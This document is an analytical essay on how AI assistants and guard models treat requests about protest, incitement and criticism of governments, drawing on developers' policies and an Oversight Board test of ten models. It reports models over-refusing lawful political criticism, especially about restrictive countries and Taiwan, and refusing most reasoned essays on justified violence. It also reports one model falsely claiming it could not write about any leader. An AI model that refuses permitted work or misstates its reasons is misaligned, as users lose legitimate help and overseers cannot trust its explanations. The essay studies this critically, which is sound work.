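An AI assistant decides how to respond to a request before anything is published. If a user asks for a speech calling people into the streets, the assistant can't know who will hear it, or whether they will be angry or armed. The user may be an organiser, a novelist or a student of rhetoric. The assistant usually has only the wording of the request and the earlier conversation, which is less information than the Brandenburg and Rabat tests require.

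Unlike a platform, an assistant can write a requested speech without the violent passage, or ask what the speech is for. "Write a leaflet attacking the housing officials" is almost certainly a request for criticism, and a short question would confirm it. A user planning violence can lie, so asking helps mainly with honest users whose requests are ambiguous.

### Training and screening

Developers train AI assistants to decline some requests and to answer others in part. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company changed its guidance from refusals to "safe completion", in which the assistant gives whatever help it safely can.

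Developers can also run a guard model on the user's request, the assistant's answer or both. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, real-time safeguards may block some answers, but a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among its detection tools. Trained staff assess the conversations these tools flag because software may miss "intent or nuance", according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI also looks for warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several.

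Combining an assistant's own refusals with a guard model stops more harmful requests but also blocks more lawful ones. If the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of lawful requests about protest and the guard model wrongly blocks 4% of the rest, together they stop 8.8% of lawful requests. If the assistant complies with 10% of harmful requests and the guard model misses a fifth of those answers, 2% of harmful requests get through. The 2% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the guard model does no worse on requests the assistant failed to refuse, when a disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other.

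The table compares the violence categories of three widely used screening systems, in versions from 2024 and 2025.

| System | What its violence categories cover | Does it name intent, imminence or likelihood? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Answers that enable, encourage or endorse violent crime | No |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Instructions for violence or weapons, and depictions of violence | No, but it has a "controversial" label for cases that depend on context |
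| OpenAI's moderation service | Depictions of violence, threatening harassment, threatening hate, and advice on violent wrongdoing | Intent, but only for self-harm |

None of the three has a category for incitement in the legal sense, which is understandable because a guard model has no more information about the eventual audience than the assistant does. But a category that includes depictions of violence can catch a history of a revolution, and one that includes endorsement of violence can catch an essay on whether tyrants may be overthrown by force.

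### What the developers' rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of its services for threats, intimidation, and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Anthropic's more detailed policy, which took effect on 12 November according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, bars users from inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism, and from promoting any act of violence or intimidation against people, animals or property. Neither company's rules on violence require the violence to be imminent or likely.

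OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", much as TikTok does with threats. OpenAI applies this test flexibly, because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, weapon or time.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits the assistant from praising, endorsing or aiding "extremist agendas that promote violence", but allows it to discuss them factually or critically in news, history and education (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user requests a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the terrorist group ISIS. The assistant should refuse to write it, even with a disclaimer, but can explain how such pamphlets work and how families can counter them. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency,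 on 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

The two companies differ more on peaceful politics. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, but its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning narrowly, as mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaigner may get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but not with producing or sending campaign posts and emails at scale. Anthropic doesn't ban campaigning itself, but it prohibits deceptive political content and encouraging the disruption of "electoral or civic processes". The rule on disruption would cover a call to blockade a vote count. Anthropic also forbids using its models to identify specific content for a government to censor.

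The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates violence, incitement or violent extremism, with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers tell users not to break local laws, and that some of Google's and Anthropic's published principles refer to human rights. The rule about local laws conflicts with those principles in countries where it is a crime to criticise the king.

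### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

In March 2026, the Board tested how ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI handle that conflict. It chose ten jurisdictions for the test. Five actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the United States). For each jurisdiction, the researchers named four targets: an office, a person, an institution and the government as a whole.

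They used seven prompts, all in English:

- two requests for criticism: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick
- three yes-or-no questions about whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest
- two requests involving violence: a reasoned argument that violence against the target was justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

The researchers sent each prompt five times and obtained 13,524 usable answers. A classifier sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Evasive answers, such as a flyer that was neutral about its target, counted as refusals.

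| Type of request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The averages don't reflect the large differences between models, which can be seen in eight models' refusal rates for flyers and limericks.

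| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each. A company that measured only the gap between countries would rate the model well despite these refusals.

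Most models were more willing to write a limerick than a flyer, which people can use to organise. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. It sometimes said it could not write such material about any political leader, which was plainly false. As with LLM moderators, a model's explanation for refusing is poor evidence of the cause.

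### What the refusals show

The Oversight Board concludes that models reflect repressive speech laws outside the countries where those laws apply, but says it can't determine why. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, calls that conclusion the "clear implication" of the results in *An Export We Don't Want*.

Taiwan's results complicate that reading. Taiwan protects political speech, yet the models refused requests about it at the fifth-highest rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive countries. No Taiwanese law explains the higher rate. The models may have learned to avoid subjects that are contentious or connected with China, and repressive laws may be only one thing that makes a subject contentious.

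Training data could contribute, since a Nature study found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and can influence models' answers about China, according to Fortune (2026). But Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The two models probably learned from similar text, so later training more likely explains that difference.

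The models may also have refused to write the flyer to protect the user. The prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the country's name, and did not include the user's location. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, but a model given only this text could have assumed the user was in Beijing, where making a flyer might lead to prison. Some refusals did mention risks to individuals. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it didn't test that request. Adding "in Brisbane" to the prompt would show whether the models were trying to protect the user or avoiding criticism of the government.

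An assistant that refuses to write a flyer for a dissident in order to protect them withholds help from someone who usually understands the danger better than it does. It would be more useful to write the flyer and include a warning about the law.

The percentages don't describe what people experience in a chatbot. The researchers used the underlying models through cloud services, switched off the services' extra safety filters, and told the models to follow instructions exactly. The results therefore reflect the models' training without most of the screening. Consumer products may refuse more often, and newer models, such as OpenAI's since-released GPT-6.2, may behave differently. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the study covered only ten jurisdictions. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, with a plausible range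 of 2.8 to 27.

The Oversight Board asked developers to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, and to tell users when a law, company policy or official pressure is the reason for a refusal. It has no authority over any developer except Meta, which funds it through an independent trust and had no role in the study. No other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board when it published the results in July, according to *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026).

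Earlier tests of excessive refusal were less relevant to protest. XSTest (2023) used harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, examined six systems' policies and answers in February 2024, but those systems are long out of date. The Board's study is more recent and includes protest flyers, though none of its prompts mentions a strike.

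### Three requests

Suppose a union organiser asks for a speech urging a general strike. The rules on violence don't apply, because refusing to work isn't violence. OpenAI's ban on campaigning shouldn't apply either, because a strike is not a candidate, party or ballot measure, and a person will deliver the speech. The 2025 Model Spec allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience but not messages that exploit a particular group's characteristics to manipulate its views. It gave the example of refusing to write a series of posts that used young Britons' economic anxieties to stir up anti-government feeling. A strike speech to young nurses about their pay is uncomfortably similar, even though strike speeches are meant to appeal to workers' economic worries.

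Anthropic forbids users to break the laws of their own jurisdiction, so its assistant might refuse to write a speech for a strike organiser in a country that bans general strikes, though it would write one for an organiser in France. The rule's wording gives no reason to refuse someone in Australia who is writing about a strike in China.

A user might ask for a history of an armed uprising, such as the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943. The Model Spec's exception for factual discussion covers this request, and Anthropic's rule doesn't prohibit it because describing violence is different from promoting it. The assistant should therefore write the history, including the fighters' own reasons for taking up arms. If the user also wants exact instructions for making the fighters' petrol bombs, the assistant should leave those out, because the 2025 Model Spec made no historical exception for detailed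 instructions that could cause harm.

It is harder to decide whether the account may conclude that the rebels were right. Few people would object to that conclusion about Warsaw, but a user might ask for the same conclusion about a current insurgency. The assistant would then have to decide whether the rebels' cause is an "extremist agenda", and reasonable people could disagree about that. US law protects the argument whoever the rebels are, so it doesn't require that judgment.

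A third user asks for a leaflet urging people to attack tax officials. Both companies' rules prohibit this even if the leaflet names no date, though US law might protect it if it named no time or place and nobody was likely to act on it soon. The assistant could instead offer a leaflet demanding the officials' resignation or prosecution. If the user adds an official's address and says friends are coming tonight, the request begins to resemble post D, the call to burn the hostel, and OpenAI's staff might alert the police.

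A journalist might paste in someone else's leaflet and ask for a translation. The 2025 Model Spec generally allowed the assistant to translate or classify text that a user supplied, because the user already had it, and listed content moderation among the legitimate reasons for such requests. The user's already having the text is a weaker reason to translate a call to violence, because a translation gives it new readers.

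### Whether assistants need a stricter standard than the law

The best reason for a stricter standard is that the assistant would be writing the call to violence itself, whereas a platform that leaves up a doubtful post is only tolerating someone else's words. An assistant can also produce a thousand versions for different readers. It lacks a court's evidence about whether violence is imminent or likely, and a leaflet that is harmless when the user requests it may reach an angry crowd the next day. Refusal also restricts the user less than a ban on the leaflet would, since they can still write and publish it themselves.

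That last point is less true for people who write with difficulty or in a second language, and who gain most from an assistant's help. A refusal built into a model can also carry over to every product that uses it. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) treats the refusals in the Board's study as censorship, though the refused requests involved no violence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against letting models choose which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society.

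The arguments for strictness support refusing the leaflet about tax officials, but not a strike speech or a flyer against a king, and they give only weak support for refusing an essay on whether violence can ever be justified. Yet most of the models refused more than nine in ten of the Board's requests involving violence, half of which asked only for a reasoned argument. Gemini 3 Flash supplied that argument 46% of the time, drawing on the right to revolution, just war theory and the old debate about killing tyrants. Somebody could copy a paragraph of such an essay onto a leaflet, but similar paragraphs are already available in library books.
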